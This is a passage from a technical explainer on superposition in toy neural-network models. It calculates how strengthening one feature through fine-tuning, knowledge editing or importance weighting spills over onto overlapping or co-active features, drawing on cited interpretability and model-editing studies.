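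These totals assume a push on the hidden layer with the readouts held fixed. In a tied step that moves only W_i, each cross-response shifts half as much per unit of own response gained, so the pentagon's total is 0.375 in the column and another 0.375 in the row. For a matrix between two layers with evenly spread directions, the shifts cover the whole grid of responses, and their smallest possible total is (n/m)² − 1, which is 5.25 for two pentagons.

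Elhage and colleagues found that the shapes formed by features tended to occupy mutually perpendicular parts of the hidden layer. Strengthening a feature in such a model would disturb only the few others in the same shape, though real networks may not have this geometry.

### What a ReLU and a negative bias hide

The last column of the table assumes that the biases are zero and that the push is along W_i. In the first three shapes, every overlap is negative, so the push moves the other outputs further below zero and they stay at zero after the ReLU. In the pentagon, only the neighbours' 0.19 remains after the ReLU. Tilting the push away from W_1 does not help, because it lowers one neighbour's output but raises the other's, and the sum of their squares grows. How often the hidden shifts still reach the readouts depends on sparsity and co-activation, which the next section covers.

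As the last section showed, a negative bias can hide small positive shifts too. When feature i is active at strength x_i, output j stays at zero as long as x_i G_ij + b_j is negative. If all arrows have the same length, a push along W_i that raises readout i by g raises this value by g cos θ, where θ is the angle between W_i and W_j. The output therefore stays at zero until the gain reaches

g = −(x_i G_ij + b_j) / cos θ

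Beyond that point, output j rises by cos θ for every further unit of gain.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) lets us calculate how much of this slack remains after training. It derives an exact formula for the toy model's loss when one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant factor, a positive overlap G_ij adds (G_ij + b_i)³/G_ij to the loss if the bias b_i lies between −G_ij and 0. If the bias is below −G_ij, the overlap adds nothing, because the ReLU removes it at every strength.

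Minimising the formula for a pentagon gives arrows with a squared length of about 1.37, biases of about −0.28 and an overlap between neighbours of about 0.42. When feature 1 is at half strength, its neighbours are at about −0.07 before the ReLU, so readout 1 can gain about 0.23 before their outputs rise above zero. Once feature 1 is above about two thirds of its full strength, there is no slack, and even the smallest push changes the neighbours' outputs. More negative biases would create more slack, but they would also reduce more weak features to zero. At −0.28, the model outputs zero for any feature with a strength below about 0.2.

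The cube in the formula also means that an overlap just past the threshold adds very little to the loss. Ordinary training would therefore do little to counter a spillover that has just become visible.

### Hidden layers with many dimensions

The hidden layers of language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there the same total shift can take a different form. As the first section noted, the squared overlaps of n unit arrows in m dimensions add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap:

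average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, this bound approaches 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 1/√m. The largest overlap is at least the square root of the bound, a result known as the Welch bound.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound gives a typical overlap of 0.03, so raising one readout by 0.1 shifts a typical other readout by only 0.003. But across all 9,999 other readouts, the total squared shift per unit gained is n/m − 1 = 9, six times the pentagon's. Careful packing makes little difference at this scale, because random arrows have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which gives a total of about 10 instead of 9.

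Small overlaps are also easier to suppress with a negative bias. With random directions and one feature active at full strength, a bias of −0.1 would keep all but about eight of the 9,999 other outputs at zero. Most of those would stay at zero after a small push, at least until other active features add their own interference.

All the overlaps can have the same size only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. In a plane that limit is three, so the arrows of a triangle can have equal overlaps but those of a pentagon cannot. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained versions of the toy model in which some features were more frequent than others, and adjusted the weight decay so that the models represented nearly all the features. About m²/2 of the features, mostly the frequent ones, had arrows longer than one, and their average squared overlap was close to the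 lower bound. The rarer features had shorter arrows and larger overlaps. Strengthening a rare feature in such a model would probably shift its neighbours' readouts more than strengthening a common one would.

They also examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, which supports the estimate for one layer and one simple choice of features. A few overlaps could also be large even if the average is small, and these would matter most for spillover.

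Research on knowledge editing offers some evidence about those. Editing methods change a fact in a language model by altering a weight matrix in one of its layers. The matrix turns an activation that stands for a subject, the key, into a vector that carries the fact. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the rule that several leading methods use, which meets the new target exactly while disturbing the other stored facts as little as possible in total squared error. An edit at key k_i then changes the result for another key k_j by a fraction

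p = (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i)

of the edit, where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. This is the shift that the best push in the toy model causes in readout j, with keys in place of feature directions. (C includes the edited key and A leaves feature i out, but this does not affect the ratio.) The fraction is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after a rescaling that makes the activations vary equally in all directions.

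Hu and colleagues found non-zero fractions in every layer of every model they examined, from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. The fractions had a sharp peak near zero and heavy tails, so even the best single edit would leave most other facts almost unchanged but alter a few much more. In larger models the keys were closer to perpendicular. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, but a key is a whole activation, which can contain many features, so two keys may also overlap because their subjects share features.

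The denominator of the fraction corresponds to W_iᵀ A⁻¹ W_i in the least-shift formula. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide it by the strength of the penalty on disturbing other facts and call the result the editability E. They prove that a penalised edit achieves a fraction E/(1 + E) of the requested change. They then measured E for 10,000 edits to a LLaMA model and GPT-J, leaving out the directions the models use most. Edits with low editability usually failed and barely disturbed other facts. Edits with high editability succeeded more often but did more damage. This is consistent with the formula, in which a high value means less spillover for a fixed gain, because the edits with high editability gained more.

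### A bound for other differentiable models

The proofs so far require known feature directions and linear readouts. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower bound on spillover that applies to any sufficiently smooth model, whether or not anyone has identified its features. It concerns a model that someone fine-tunes on a few examples and then evaluates on a different population of inputs. The bound uses three definitions, given here for a model with a single output:

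- **Spillover loss** is half the average squared change in the model's output over the evaluation population.
- **The fine-tuning tangent space** contains every combination of the output's gradients on the fine-tuning examples, taken at the original weights. Small gradient steps move the weights almost entirely within this space.
- **Tangent-space overlap**, γ, describes how strongly movements in that space affect the evaluation population. For each direction in the space, take a weight movement of length one and calculate the root-mean-square change in output that it causes, to first order. γ is the smallest of these values.

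With |r| as the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples (the square root of the sum of their squares), the theorem gives

spillover loss ≥ c (γ |r| / σ)²

where c is a constant and σ is the most that a weight movement of length one can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, again to first order. The weights have to move by a distance of at least about |r|/σ to correct the errors. They move almost entirely within the tangent space, where every unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ.

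The simplest case is a linear model with output θ · x and one fine-tuning example x_1, on which the output is too low by e. Gradient descent removes the error by moving the weights θ by e x_1/|x_1|², which changes the output on another input x by e (x · x_1)/|x_1|². Here σ is |x_1| and γ² is the average of (x · x_1)²/|x_1|², so the spillover loss is exactly ½(γe/σ)².

Training the readout weights of output 1 in the toy model is an example of this, with the hidden layer as the input. On the unit pentagon, x_1 = W_1. If the evaluation inputs are the other four features, each active alone at full strength and equally often, then γ² is their average squared overlap with feature 1, which is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and the spillover loss is 0.1875e².

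Awasthi and colleagues' theorem establishes that spillover is unavoidable at large overlap only for plain gradient descent, although they describe it without that restriction. For the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with feature 2 as the whole evaluation population, γ = 0.6 and gradient descent causes a spillover loss of 0.18e². Changing the readout vector by e × (1, −0.75) instead corrects the same error with no spillover. The span condition shows when every possible change must cause spillover.

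The theorem also has several other assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, and gradient descent continues until the model fits the fine-tuning examples.
- There are few fine-tuning examples. Because γ is a minimum over the whole tangent space, adding examples can only lower it, so the bound becomes weaker as the dataset grows.
- The initial errors are small enough, and the gradients change slowly enough near the original weights, that the model behaves almost linearly in its weights throughout fine-tuning.

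No particular architecture is necessary, and the model does not have to be infinitely wide, as it does in some related theory. However, the last assumption excludes fine-tuning that substantially changes the model's internal representations.

In the linear case, a penalty on moving the weights does not prevent spillover, because it shortens the movement along x_1 without changing its direction. Halving the movement halves both the gain and the shift in other outputs, so the shift per unit gained stays the same, while the spillover loss falls to a quarter.

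### The experiments

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on small models with synthetic data. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors from either population A or population B. Most of the variation in each population's vectors lay within a six-dimensional subspace. The researchers set the overlap between the two subspaces from 0 to 1 by having them share anywhere from none to all six of their basis directions. They first trained a linear model and a small network with one attention layer on 5,000 examples from both populations. They then trained both models for 50 steps on a few examples from A alone, with altered target values. Finally, they measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 new inputs from B and averaged each condition over 40 trials.

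With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B rose from 0.0026 at zero overlap to 0.1555 at full overlap in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The change closely followed the tangent-space overlap computed from the gradients. A two-layer ReLU network showed the same trend. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, so the pattern also appeared outside the plain gradient descent that the theorem covers.

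Fine-tuning can affect even inputs that are far from the fine-tuning examples. Awasthi and colleagues gave both populations the same mean but gave B up to 64 or 80 times the variance of A (their appendix and main text give different figures). This put inputs from B further from the fine-tuning examples on average, yet the spillover increased. However, the test also changed the size of the inputs, and in a linear model the same weight change produces a larger change in output when the inputs are larger. The subspace experiment is better evidence on whether distance explains the spillover, because the average squared distance between independent inputs from A and B does not depend on how many directions the subspaces share. The spillover still grew about sixtyfold in the linear model.

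Awasthi and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty substantially reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. When they fine-tuned the attention model on altered examples from both populations, it fitted them with little error. They suggest that the same mechanism could explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a language model's behaviour broadly, but say that confirming this will take a more detailed study of real language models.

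## How sparsity and co-activation change the spillover

The shifts in the last section are measured per unit gained on an input where the strengthened feature is active. How much they matter in use depends on how often such inputs occur and which other features are present on them. Training packs sparser features more tightly, so a step shifts more readouts, but sparser features are also active less often, so each shift appears on fewer inputs.

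### Tighter packing against rarer activation

Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon from five equally important features, each active with probability p = 0.05. Suppose a small step on the input weights raises readout 1. On the 5% of inputs where feature 1 is active, each neighbouring feature's value before the ReLU rises by 0.309 for every unit readout 1 gains, and each non-adjacent feature's value falls by 0.809.

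The neighbours' shifts are visible on most of those inputs, whether or not the neighbours are present. A far feature's shift is visible only when that feature is active too. For two independent features this happens on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. Averaged over all inputs, with every active feature at full strength, the squared shifts are roughly:

- for a neighbour, 0.05 × 0.309² = 0.0048
- for a far feature, 0.0025 × 0.809² = 0.0016

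The far feature's squared shift is almost seven times larger but counts for a third as much, because the feature appears a twentieth as often. The total over every combination of active features is 0.012, compared with 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 before the ReLU.

The best-known evidence for the packing side of the trade-off is the 400-feature model from the last section. Elhage and colleagues plotted its number of dimensions per stored feature as sparsity increased. The curve levels off at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features form opposite pairs that persist over a wide range of sparsity. Smaller fractions, down to 3/8, appear beyond that range.

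While the curve sits at 1/2, making features rarer does not pack them any tighter. The total squared shift per unit gained stays at 1, so its average over all inputs falls in proportion to p. Moving from 1/2 to 3/8 raises the total from 1 to 5/3, and a 40% fall in p is enough to cancel that. The five-feature models give a rough check. Before the ReLU, the average is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 at p = 0.2, where they formed pairs, and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 at p = 0.1, where they formed a pentagon. At p = 0.05 it is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.

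Packing wins only at the start. When its features were dense, the five-feature model stored only two of them, each in its own dimension, so a step on one had no spillover through overlap. The average therefore rises from zero when superposition begins and falls as the features become rarer still. (The 400-feature curve also reads 1 at the dense end, but this does not show that each stored feature had its own dimension. With equally important features that are always active, the model has no reason to prefer the feature directions to any others.)

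Does rarity still win when features are much sparser than this? Elhage and colleagues derive a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Up to a constant, the number of features that m dimensions can hold is at most

n ≈ m / (p log(1/p))

Guo and colleagues found the same scaling in trained models. The hidden-layer width needed to represent every feature was proportional to the average number of active features times log(1/p), and the number of represented features per dimension peaked around that width. As p falls, the maximum number of features per dimension therefore grows slightly more slowly than 1/p. The table uses this limit to estimate the effect of lowering p from 0.05 to 0.005 in a model that packs features as tightly as it can.

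| Total squared shift per unit gained | Grows like | Change when p falls from 0.05 to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| On inputs where the strengthened feature is active, before the ReLU | n/m | 5.7 times as large |
| Averaged over all inputs, before the ReLU | p × n/m | 0.57 times as large |
| Averaged over all inputs, counting only features that are also present | p² × n/m | 0.057 times as large |

So the two effects nearly cancel in the overall average, and sparsity reduces the spillover only slightly. The reduction is much larger for shifts that the ReLU hides until both features are present. But on inputs where the strengthened feature is active, which may be the ones that matter, sparsity makes the spillover worse. If the layer is already wide enough to hold every feature, n/m can't grow any further and only the benefit of rarity remains.

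The loss follows a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues found that once every feature has a substantial arrow, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, as expected if most of the error comes from pairs of active features. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the loss of similar models. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse, and they support some of the original findings on superposition.

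Sparsity limits some kinds of spillover less than others. A step on the readout weights changes how output 1 responds to the other features, so the change appears when any of them is active. In the pentagon at p = 0.05, at least one of the other four is active on 18.5% of inputs, nearly four times as often as feature 1. In the models with 10,000 features and 50 active on average, almost every input has several active features that overlap with the trained one. The average squared shift is about the same as for a step on the input weights, but it comes from small shifts on almost all inputs. A step on the hidden bias shifts the outputs by the same amount on every input, so sparsity does not reduce the shift.

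Features in one model can also differ in how often they are active. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Strengthening a rare feature that survives therefore spills over more onto its neighbours. If they moved from 72° to 65° away, for example, their overlaps with it would rise from 0.309 to 0.423, and the spillover would rise in proportion.

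High sparsity can also leave features overlapping even when the model has enough dimensions to give each one its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a run with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions. At 95% sparsity about 8% of features still appeared to be in superposition, and at 99% about 82% did. The cause was too little training, because a rare feature appears in few batches and so receives few useful gradients. Researchers who measure overlap at very high sparsity should first rule out undertraining.

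### The training data and the later data

The calculations so far use one activation probability throughout. But people usually strengthen a feature on a special training set and then use the model on other inputs. The training set determines how far and in which direction the weights move, and the later inputs determine how often the resulting shifts appear.

Suppose two independent features i and j are each active on 5% of general inputs, and feature i is active on every input in a narrow training set. The table shows the expected number of inputs of each kind.

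| In 1,000 inputs | General data | Narrow training set |
|---|---|---|
| Feature i active | 50 | 1,000 |
| Features i and j both active | 2.5 | 50 |
| Feature j active without i | 47.5 | 0 |

The narrow set contains twenty times as many inputs that can push feature i up, so the same number of inputs produces a much larger total change. It also contains twenty times as many inputs on which i and j are both active, even though the features are still independent. It contains no inputs with feature j alone, and only those inputs would reveal and correct a false response of output i to feature j.

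Sparsity in the original data therefore does little to limit spillover during narrow training. It still reduces the average spillover afterwards if feature i is rare in the inputs people give the model. If those inputs mostly resemble the narrow set, that benefit disappears too, and the first row of the earlier table applies.

### Perpendicular features that are active together

Overlap is not the only source of spillover. Take two features i and j with perpendicular arrows of length one, both active at full strength, and train output i alone towards a higher target. With tied weights, the output is

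W_i · (W_i + W_j)

Its gradient is 2W_i + W_j in the first arrow and W_i in the second, so the step is

change in W_i = ηe (2W_i + W_j)

change in W_j = ηe W_i

To first order, feature i's own response, W_i · W_i, rises by 4ηe. The cross-response, W_i · W_j, rises from zero to 2ηe, with ηe from the first line and ηe from the second. Feature j's own response does not change. On the training input, output i rises by 6ηe, a third of which comes from its new response to feature j.

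For example, suppose every training picture of a dog also shows a lead. A gradient step that raises the dog output on these pictures also makes that output respond to leads, even when no dog is present. Because the weights are tied, the lead output also starts responding to dogs. A picture with both features contains no information about which one should raise which output.

If the model has separate input and readout weights, the new response is even larger relative to the intended one. Training only the readout weights adds ηe(W_i + W_j) to r_i, so output i's responses to features i and j both increase by ηe. Training only the input weights has the same result, because it adds ηe r_i to both W_i and W_j.

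Co-activation can cause more spillover than overlap does. Suppose feature j is perpendicular to feature i and active at full strength on a fraction c of the training inputs, while feature i is active on all of them and the error is the same each time. With tied weights, the cross-response then increases by c/2 for each unit increase in feature i's own response. For a feature that overlaps with feature i but is never active, the increase is half the cosine of the angle between them. A perpendicular feature that is active on 31% of training inputs therefore receives as much spillover as a pentagon neighbour that is never active, and one that is active on all of them receives more than three times as much.

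A wider hidden layer would not prevent this. Even the lifted model, which gives every connection between features its own weight, would raise the connection from j to i as much as the one from i to itself. Including output j in the loss would not help on the first step either, since output j is already correct on this input. Training inputs that contain feature j without feature i would help, because output i's response to them would be an error that training could correct.

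The two sources of spillover combine in a simple formula when only the readout weights move. If the training input has feature strengths x and all arrows have length one, then the response of output i to feature k changes by

ηe ( x_k + Σ_(j≠k) x_j G_jk )

The first term comes from feature k being present, and the sum comes from its overlap with the other features present. On the pentagon, suppose features 1 and 3 are both fully active and we train output 1. Output 1's response to feature 1 rises by only (1 − 0.809)ηe = 0.191ηe, but its response to feature 2 rises by (0.309 + 0.309)ηe = 0.618ηe. The response to feature 2 rises more than three times as much, even though feature 2 was absent and we meant to strengthen the response to feature 1, because the arrows of features 1 and 3 sum to a vector that points along feature 2's arrow. The effect is milder with the tied step, where the response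 to feature 2 rises 0.39 times as much as the response to feature 1.

### Where training places features that occur together

Real features are often correlated, and these correlations affect how ordinary training arranges the features' directions. Elhage and colleagues tested this with two kinds of artificial feature sets. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, though with separate random strengths. An image model might have such a set for fur, ears and eyes. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

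Correlated features became perpendicular when there was room. Six features in three dimensions, in two correlated sets of three, often formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set and perpendicular to the other two in its own. In a larger model, the features within each correlated set were nearly perpendicular, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Correlated features that could not be perpendicular ended up side by side, with positive overlap.

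With even less room, correlated features merged. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the partners next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into a single direction that represented roughly the sum of the two features' strengths and lost the difference between them. Elhage and colleagues report that anticorrelated features instead tend to share the same shape and have negative overlaps, ideally as opposite pairs.

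The ReLU explains this preference because it makes negative overlap harmless only when the other feature is absent. When one feature in an anticorrelated set is active, the others are always absent, whereas in a correlated set they are always present.

We can calculate the spillover for each arrangement as before. Let g be the cosine between the equal-length arrows for features i and j, and suppose both features are fully active while we train output i. With tied weights, each unit increase in feature i's own response then raises the cross-response by (1 + g)/(2 + g) and feature j's own response by g/(2 + g).

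| Arrangement | Cosine g | Cross-response, trained with i alone | Cross-response, trained with both | Own response of j, trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | −1 | −0.5, hidden by the ReLU | no step | no step |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Side by side in a hexagon | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Merged into one direction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A tied step with only feature i active never changes another feature's own response, but a step with both features active changes it whenever their directions overlap, as the last column shows. The opposite pair produces no step because the two features cancel and leave output i at zero.

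On data like those the model originally saw, the visible spillover therefore tends to affect features that occur together with the strengthened one. It comes from their joint presence in the training inputs and, if the features are side by side or merged rather than perpendicular, also from their overlap. Anticorrelated features have large negative overlaps, but the ReLU hides the resulting shifts because the features are never present at the same time.

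A narrow training set can change this by combining features that appeared separately in the original data. Suppose the earlier training gave features i and j opposite directions, and a narrow training input contains i at full strength and j at half strength. Output i is 0.5, so the gradient passes through the ReLU. With tied weights, the step raises feature i's own response by 3ηe and lowers feature j's by ηe.

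Real text differs from these artificial sets because many of its correlations are redundant, so a few shared directions can capture much of the variation. Overlap between correlated words can therefore help. Prieto and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 words and found that "Christmas" alone produced a readout of 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest. "Beatles" alone had a readout close to zero, but in 81% of the validation texts that contained it, the surrounding words made its readout more accurate. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the readout down when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

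The amount of this overlap depends on the number of hidden dimensions and on weight decay. Prieto and colleagues tested twelve artificial features that were correlated cyclically, like the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle with correlated features side by side. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular. In the models trained on text, clusters of related words weakened as the hidden layer widened but came back with weight decay.

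Weight decay favours shared directions because they allow shorter arrows. If the model gives each of 10,000 words an arrow of length one and filters interference with the ReLU, the squared lengths add up to 10,000. With an exact projection onto m shared directions, they add up to only m. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when a model learns each solution, and they have studied this only in simple models, mostly autoencoders with tied weights. A later section covers evidence that related concepts also lie close together in language models.

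Helpful overlap still causes spillover in a training step. Strengthening "December" would raise the value of "Christmas" in every text that mentions December. If Christmas is present, this might bring its readout closer to 1 or push it too high, and if it is absent, the increase would reduce the margin below zero that prevents a false readout. Training the "Beatles" output on real texts about the band would also strengthen its response to the other words in those texts, which already contribute much of the readout.

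### Effective interference

Overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to which features affect each other in practice. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that also includes how the features are used. For two features with arrows of length one, it is

effective interference = G_ij × π_ij × M_ij

where π_ij is the fraction of inputs on which both are active and M_ij is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. For two independent neighbours in the pentagon with p = 0.05 and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 0.309 × 0.0025 × 0.25 = 0.00019. If two features with the same activation probability were always active together, an overlap of only 0.015 would give the same value.

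The measure comes from the squared length of the sum of all active features' arrows. It is positive when the pair makes this sum longer on average than the two features would separately, and negative when the pair makes it shorter. Costa and Tolooshams call these cases constructive and destructive, but point out that the sign doesn't indicate whether the interaction makes the reconstruction more accurate.

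They also calculate how one gradient step changes the overlap of two active features. Their model is a sparse autoencoder with tied weights, arrows of length one and no biases. It reads strengths z_i and z_j from an activation, and the loss is the squared error in rebuilding that activation. After a small step, with the arrows rescaled to length one,

change in G_ij ≈ −2η G_ij |z_i W_i − z_j W_j|²

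The squared length on the right is never negative, so the overlap shrinks towards zero whatever its sign. With an overlap of 0.309, both strengths at 1 and η = 0.1, the overlap falls by 0.085 to about 0.22. This reduction occurs only on inputs where both features are active, so training separates features that are often active together more than features that rarely are.

This result differs from the earlier calculation because the training target is different. In that calculation, a step with both features active created an overlap between perpendicular arrows. Costa and Tolooshams train the model to reproduce an activation, whereas the target of a strengthening step contains more of one feature than the activation does. In the toy model, if both features are fully active and the loss compares both outputs with their true strengths, the overlap of two unit arrows changes by −4ηG_ij(1 + G_ij),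 which also shrinks it. Ordinary training can therefore separate two features that occur together, and a later step that strengthens one of them can bring them back towards each other.

The result depends on the arrows having length one. Without that constraint, the step is certain to reduce a positive overlap only if the two arrows' squared lengths add up to more than 2/(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. At 60° the threshold is 1.33. If the arrows are shorter, their overlap can stay the same or increase, which fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that weight decay favours helpful overlap.

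Costa and Tolooshams then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 40 active at a time. If the active directions were chosen at random, a given pair would be active together on about six word fragments in a million, so most overlaps would almost never matter.

In the most constrained version, with tied weights, unit-length vectors and no biases, the total squared overlap rose during training while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. Feature pairs that were often and strongly active together were mostly close to perpendicular. So the autoencoders reduced overlap where it had the most effect, rather than across all pairs. This agrees with the one-step calculation, even though the experiments used many active features, batches of inputs and the Adam optimiser.

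When the autoencoders had more freedom, more of the frequent pairs kept a positive overlap. The change was largest with separate reading and writing weights, where the constructive and destructive contributions together came to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. For the frequent pairs, one feature's readout vector was close to perpendicular to the other's direction. As with the readout vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) in an earlier section, this removes interference, but a later step on the readout weights can still cause spillover.

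Similar patterns appeared in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits and in autoencoders that another group had trained on two language models. However, the directions the autoencoders learned may not match the language models' own features. Even autoencoders of the same type learned substantially different directions when trained from different random starts.

Effective interference also leaves out some of the spillover calculated here. It is zero for perpendicular features, even though training on inputs that contain both can link them strongly. It is also zero for two features that are never active together, even though strengthening one can raise the other's output on inputs where the other is absent, as with the wolf output on pictures of dogs. Finding the readouts at risk also requires knowing which features are active in the training inputs and how often the strengthened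 feature will be active later.

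## How importance changes the spillover

Most of the steps so far came from a loss that rewarded increasing one feature and gave the others little or no weight. A developer can also favour a feature while still training on everything else, for example by putting extra weight on errors about dogs. In the toy model, this means raising one importance I_i while keeping the features' true strengths as the targets and leaving the other terms of the loss unchanged. The location of the minimum depends only on the ratios between importances, because multiplying them all by the same positive number just rescales the loss.

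### The balance in a pentagon

Take inputs on which exactly one feature is active, at full strength, and fix all biases at zero. The loss is then

L = Σ_i I_i (1 − G_ii)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j ReLU(G_ij)²

These are the feature-benefit and interference sums from the first section, except that the ReLU removes negative overlaps from the interference sum. Weaker inputs only multiply the whole expression by a constant, because without a bias the readouts are proportional to input strength.

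A gradient step on this loss changes W_i by

η [ 4 I_i (1 − G_ii) W_i − 2 Σ_j (I_i + I_j) G_ij W_j ]

where j runs over the features whose overlap with i is positive. As in the earlier step on a loss that scored all outputs, the first term lengthens W_i and the others push it away from these features. Each overlap carries both importances because it causes two errors, one at output j when feature i is active and one at output i when feature j is active.

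In a regular pentagon with equal importances, the two neighbours' arrows add up to 2 cos 72° times W_1, so every term points along W_1. If s is the squared length of the arrows, the terms cancel when 1 − s = 2s cos²72°, which gives

s = 1 / (1 + 2 cos²72°) ≈ 0.84

At this length, each feature's own response is 0.84 and each neighbour's false response is 0.26. The total loss is 0.80, compared with 0.955 for the length-one arrows in the first section.

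### A small rise in one importance

Now raise I_1 from 1 to 1 + ε and take one step. The old terms still cancel, so only the extra weight on output 1's errors moves anything. Output 1 makes two kinds of error. It responds too weakly to its own feature, and it responds falsely to features 2 and 5. Correcting both gives

change in W_1 = 4ηε s cos²72° × W_1

change in W_2 and in W_5 = −2ηε s cos 72° × W_1

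Feature 1's arrow gets longer. Its neighbours' arrows move away from it, and since they partly point in its direction, they also get shorter. Feature 1's own response rises by 8ηε s² cos²72°, while each neighbour's falls by half that. The two far features' arrows do not move, because the ReLU blocks output 1's gradient on their inputs.

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, feature 1's own response rises from 0.840 to 0.845 and each neighbour's drops to 0.837. The table gives the full grid of responses, with each change divided by feature 1's gain.

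| Response (before the ReLU) | At balance | Change per unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| Own response of 1 | 0.84 | +1 |
| Own responses of 2 and 5 | 0.84 | −0.5 |
| Own responses of 3 and 4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Cross-responses 1–2 and 1–5 | 0.26 | −0.65 |
| Cross-responses 2–3 and 4–5 | 0.26 | +0.65 |
| Cross-response 3–4 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Cross-responses 1–3 and 1–4 | −0.68 | −0.40 |
| Cross-responses 2–4 and 3–5 | −0.68 | +0.65 |
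| Cross-response 2–5 | −0.68 | −0.5 |

The far features keep their own responses, but feature 2 has moved towards feature 3, and feature 5 towards feature 4. Those pairs now interfere more, by exactly as much as feature 1's interference with its neighbours has fallen. The changes in the last three rows appear only when both features in the pair are active.

In the pentagon, feature 1 gains as much as its two neighbours lose together. Its gain also equals the total that the other features lose in any balanced arrangement whose features are interchangeable, like the corners of a regular shape. In such an arrangement, lengthening every arrow by the same small fraction leaves the total loss unchanged to first order, and by symmetry it leaves each output's error unchanged too. The step follows the gradient of output 1's error, so it has no component along this uniform lengthening, and the sum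 of the squared lengths stays the same. In an opposite pair, the only other feature therefore loses the full amount.

Frequency has the same effect as importance in this setting. Raising I_1 adds weight to output 1's errors on all inputs, while making feature 1 more frequent adds weight to all outputs' errors on inputs with feature 1. Because G is symmetric, the two sets of errors have the same sum, so both changes produce the same step. This fits an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, who made one feature of the pentagon more frequent and found that the others moved away from it. Their model also had learned biases and some inputs with several active features, so the agreement covers only the direction of the movement, not its size.

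Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern among 10,000 features of equal importance whose frequencies followed a power law. More frequent features were more likely to have a substantial arrow and took up more of the hidden layer. The layer also had to be wider before every feature had such an arrow, because the rarest features still lacked one at smaller widths.

### What a learned negative bias alters

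We can repeat the calculation for a pentagon with learned biases using the exact loss formula from Chen and colleagues. In this pentagon, the squared length is 1.37 and the biases are −0.28. Each neighbour's own response still falls by half as much as feature 1's rises, and the far arrows still do not move. The biases also stay the same on the first step, because b_1 affects only output 1's errors and already has the best value for them.

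The step is smaller because the negative bias has removed most of the false responses, which leaves less error for the extra importance to act on. The same rise in I_1 moves feature 1's own response only about 40% as far.

In the extreme case where every active feature has full strength and no two are ever active together, the pentagon from the first section, with squared length 1.447 and biases of −0.447, reproduces every input exactly. Raising a feature's importance then produces no gradient step, because importance only multiplies existing errors, whereas raising a target creates a new one.

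### When a large rise removes another feature

Larger changes in importance can make a different arrangement of the features better. The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and its strength when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the model stores them in opposite directions with arrows of length one, it makes errors only when both are active. Each readout then misses by the smaller of the two strengths, whose average square is 1/6, so

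loss of storing both = p² (I_1 + I_2) / 6

If the model drops a feature instead, the best it can do is to output that feature's average strength, p/2, every time. The loss is the feature's variance times its importance:

loss of dropping feature i = I_i (p/3 − p²/4)

Guo and colleagues' formula for the loss from an unrepresented feature reduces to the same expression for these strengths. Setting the two losses equal shows that storing both features is better when I_2/I_1 is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p).

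| Activation probability p | Drop feature 2 if I_2 is below | Drop feature 1 if I_2 is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

(I_1 is 1 throughout.)

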